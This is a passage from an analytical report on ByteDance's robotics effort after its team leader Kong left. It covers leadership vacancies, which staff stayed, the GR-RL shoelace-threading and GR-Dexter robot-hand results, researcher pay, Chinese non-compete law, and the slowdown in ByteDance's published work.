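It is unknown whether the reorganisation drove Kong out. Song calls 2025 an apparent turning point in his column, but this is a guess from the order of events. He also reports, without giving a source or date, that Zhang Yiming had earlier joined an internal discussion with the robotics team and decided to invest more in it. If this is true, ByteDance was not neglecting robots when Kong left, and some of its later spending was already planned.

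### Who left and who stayed

In June 2025 ByteDance advertised three leadership jobs in robotics. They were for a head of products, a head of engineering and a head of embodied foundation models, according to United Daily News, which cited the Chinese business site 36Kr. The third job, which covered perception, reinforcement learning and world models, was the closest to Kong's former work. 36Kr thought the openings might reflect a change of structure and strategy, and the number of posts does suggest that ByteDance wanted more than a replacement for Kong.

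A year later, ByteDance was apparently still searching. In June 2026 its Chinese research site listed an opening for a head of embodied foundation models. The same month, AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture* cited a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the company wanted a head of embodied intelligence technology to plan its whole robotics business. ByteDance may have filled one of these jobs in the meantime and then lost the person, but no report names anyone who held either.

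AI Technology Review reported "several" resignations but named no one, so author lists are again the best check. GR-3 had 20 authors besides Kong. Twelve of them are also on GR-RL, which ByteDance published in December 2025, and eight are on GR-Dexter, from January 2026. But GR-RL also lists Kong, six months after he left, so a name on it does not prove that someone still worked at ByteDance. It also lists Wanli Peng, whose name was on Xiaomi's papers by July 2026. GR-Dexter lists neither of them and is probably the better guide to who stayed.

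Hongtao Wu and Xin Xiao, who both worked on GR-3's architecture, are not listed on either later paper. They may have left ByteDance or moved to unpublished projects. Four of the eight people who continued to GR-Dexter worked on its model or data, so ByteDance still had people with first-hand knowledge of GR-3. But it seems to have lost more of that knowledge, at least from its published work, than you would expect from the count of 12 out of 20.

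### Lacing a shoe

*GR-RL* (Li, Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained GR-3 to thread a shoelace, a job that needs millimetre precision with materials that bend. The paper identified two reasons why copying people doesn't work well here. Even skilled operators hesitate, miss and try again, and the model learns to do the same. The robot's control software also smooths each movement before carrying it out, so the robot never does exactly what the model learned.

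The team dealt with this in three stages. It began by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt was going, with a reward only for attempts that ended in success. Because most recordings ended that way, the team created examples of failure by marking the moments when an operator started over and cutting copies of the recording there. The critic's estimate then dropped whenever the lace missed the hole, and the team removed the parts of the recordings where it dropped sharply.

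Next, the team doubled the data by mirroring it. It flipped the images, swapped the two wrist-camera views, reversed the movements left to right and changed "the hole on the left" to "the hole on the right".

The robot practised by trial and error only in the last stage. Flow matching already starts each movement from random numbers, so GR-RL added a small network that learned which starting numbers tended to lead to success. Adding random changes to the arm's movements instead would almost never get a lace through an eyelet.

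| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GR-3, copying all the recordings | 45.7% |
| Bad parts removed | 61.6% |
| Mirrored data added | 72.7% |
| Practice on the robot | 83.3% |

Cleaning and mirroring the recordings accounted for 27 of the 37.6 points gained, and practice accounted for the rest. The failure rate fell by more than two thirds, a large improvement on the best model from Kong's time, but on only one task.

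It is not quite clear whether the 83.3 per cent success rate is for one eyelet or several. The abstract describes threading several, but the team rewarded the robot for threading one, and its breakdown of failures also follows a single eyelet, from picking up the lace to pulling it tight. If 83.3 per cent is the rate for one, the robot would thread four in a row only about 48 per cent of the time.

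The GR-RL paper acknowledges that the robot's behaviour could become unstable during practice, and it leaves feeding the improvement back into the general model for later work. GR-RL was therefore a specialised model built on GR-3, not its successor. Physical Intelligence, one of the leading companies in the field, had published a similar system, π*0.6, a few weeks earlier, so ByteDance was working on the same problem at about the same time.

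The robot had also improved. ByteMini-v2's arms could lift a maximum of 3.15 kilograms, up from 1.4, and its base took up about a fifth less floor space.

### From grippers to hands

GR-3 had worked with simple grippers. The *GR-Dexter Technical Report*, dated 1 January 2026, describes a version for two robot hands, each with 21 degrees of freedom. Motors drive 16 of these and linkages move the other five, although ByteDance's website lists all 21 as active. Each finger has three motors in the palm, and sensors on the fingertips measure pressure.

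More joints make it harder to collect data, because the operator has to steer two arms and ten fingers at once with a virtual reality headset and gloves. The team recorded only about 20 hours of such data for each of its two main tests. It supplemented these recordings with images and text from the web, public recordings from other robots and more than 800 hours of tracked human hand movements. To use a movement made by a different hand, the team matched the positions of the fingertips and ignored how the other joints moved to reach them.

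In the first test, the robot tidied a make-up table. With familiar layouts, GR-Dexter succeeded 97 per cent of the time, and a version trained only on the robot recordings succeeded 96 per cent of the time. With new layouts, GR-Dexter fell to 89 per cent and the simpler version to 64 per cent. GR-Dexter's advantage came from the web data, which had also mattered most for GR-3. In the second test, the robot picked up objects and put them in a container. GR-Dexter succeeded 93 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 85 per cent with new ones. The recordings from other robots also helped here, mainly by making its grip more accurate.

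The robots and objects differed from those in GR-3's tests, so these figures don't measure progress since GR-3. ByteDance compared GR-Dexter only with simpler versions of itself.

GR-Dexter is the clearest sign that ByteDance could carry on without Kong, since the paper does not credit him, though some of the groundwork dates from his time. ByteDance published the first version of GR-Dexter's hand in July 2025, about a month after he left, and GR-Dexter reuses GR-3's design and web data.

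### Partners, a start-up and a third boss

In October 2025, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine, also signed a cooperation agreement with a subsidiary of the carmaker Seres. United Daily News reported that the two companies would explore producing and using humanoid robots in large numbers. The partnership could give ByteDance, which has no car factory, access to one, but no results are known.

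In January 2026 ByteDance joined a 1 billion yuan funding round for X Square Robot (自变量机器人), a Chinese robot AI start-up. Inc. Russia, a business site that calls the company "X-Bot", does not give ByteDance's share. The investment shows that ByteDance was willing to fund robot AI outside the company as well as inside. It is weaker evidence that ByteDance's own team had recovered, since a company may also invest in a start-up because its own work is going slowly.

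The largest change came in the spring of 2026, when Seed Robotics began reporting to Zhou Chang, who runs Seed's work on models that combine text, images and other media. LatePost reported the change in June, more than a month after it took effect. Li Hang moved to an advisory role managing academic partnerships. This was the second time in little more than a year that the leadership above the team had changed.

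LatePost's sources said that separate hardware, data and model teams had been duplicating each other's work, particularly on models, and that bringing them together should fix this. Xiaomi's robotics division reportedly had similar overlap before its reorganisation in August. Song also writes in the column that ByteDance shifted staff, computing power and data towards robotics and made it a core business of the group, but gives no figures to support this strong claim.

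The job advertisements are some evidence that ByteDance plans to manufacture robots as well as research them. In late October Seed opened positions covering humanoid hardware, robot hands, simulation and training data. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance Enters Humanoid Robotics Race as Unitree Debuts Advanced Model* (2026) counted dozens of roles, while Inc. Russia counted about ten, perhaps because one counted people wanted and the other counted job titles. The strongest evidence is an opening for a mass production manager, whom a research group would not need. ByteDance has not announced when it plans to sell a robot.

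### What researchers cost

When Kong moved, companies were paying extraordinary sums to hire a few people. In April 2026, ByteDance hired Guo Daya from the AI company DeepSeek to work on large models. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cited a LatePost report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. The same article said the Chinese robot maker UBTech was offering $18 million for an AI scientist.

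In November 2025 ByteDance advertised for a senior expert in humanoid manipulation at 95,000 to 120,000 yuan a month. The top of that range is 1.44 million yuan a year, about a seventieth of Guo's reported package. The production manager's job paid 30,000 to 40,000 yuan a month.

Kong's pay at either company is not public, and Guo's is a poor guide to it because Guo works on large models for a different part of the business and was hired almost a year after Kong left. Guo's pay does show that ByteDance could afford to compete for almost anyone it wanted to keep or recruit. If the job leading its robotics work really stayed open for a year, money is unlikely to be the main reason.

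Other robotics teams were losing senior people too. Shi Xiaoxin, who had overseen product planning at carmaker XPENG's robotics arm for more than four and a half years, resigned in early June 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaozhi Weekly News*. Days earlier, XPENG had held a meeting of nearly 1,000 employees to prepare for mass production. Chen Long and Wang Naiyan left Xiaomi that autumn to found companies. Losing a team leader after six years was therefore not unusual and does not by itself point to a problem at ByteDance.

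### What the law allows a former employer

China's Labour Contract Law allows non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor or starting a competing business for up to two years after they leave. These agreements can bind only senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The company must pay compensation every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract sets no amount, the Supreme People's Court allows an employee who has kept to the terms to claim 30 per cent of their average monthly pay over the last year in the job, or the local minimum wage if that is higher.

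In September 2025, China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published guidance meant to stop companies from overusing these agreements. It recommends compensation of at least 30 per cent of former pay, and at least 50 per cent if the restriction lasts longer than a year. The guidance is not binding, and it came out about three months after Kong left ByteDance.

Even at the higher rate, restricting someone for the full two years costs a company only one year's pay. For the manipulation expert job ByteDance advertised, that would be at most 1.44 million yuan before bonuses, which is little for a company that reportedly pays one researcher 100 million a year. Cost alone would rarely stop a large technology company from enforcing an agreement with someone it considered important.

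No known report states whether Kong had a non-compete agreement, and no dispute between him, ByteDance and Xiaomi is publicly known. His reported arrival at Xiaomi within months is not evidence of a breach, because he may never have signed one, ByteDance may have waived it, or the new job may fall outside its terms.

### Has ByteDance fallen behind?

ByteDance's published robotics work, which is the easiest part of its research to check from outside, slowed down. In June 2026 GR-RL was still the newest work on ByteDance Seed's *Robotics* page, and in August it was still the only robotics entry in the model list on Seed's website. ByteDance had kept that list up to date, replacing its language model Seed2.0 with Seed2.1 and its video model Seedance 2.0 with 2.5. All three of Xiaomi's robot models came out during this slowdown.

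The website is incomplete, since neither page mentions GR-Dexter. A company preparing a product also has reasons to publish less. Still, a gap of seven months or more after three papers in six months is the best public evidence that ByteDance lost momentum. It doesn't show how much Kong's departure contributed, because the team also changed bosses and lost other members in that period.

Test results would be a fairer measure than the number of papers, but ByteDance tested GR-RL and GR-Dexter only on its own robots and tasks. A current ByteDance model's score on RoboCasa365, where Xiaomi took the lead in July, would be more informative than any of the reorganisation reports.

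Deployed robots are harder to judge. ByteDance's logistics robots carry parcels and parts in the warehouses of Douyin, its Chinese video app, and for SF Express and BYD Electronics, according to OFweek's *ByteDance's Robotics Gambit*. This work does not need the kind of model Kong's team built. No robot running a GR model is known to work outside ByteDance's own tests, and the GR-Dexter paper ends with a notice that its technology will not go into any ByteDance product. Xiaomi had humanoids on a production line for a full shift by November. But ByteDance had no car factory while Kong was there either, so much of that gap would probably exist even if he had stayed.
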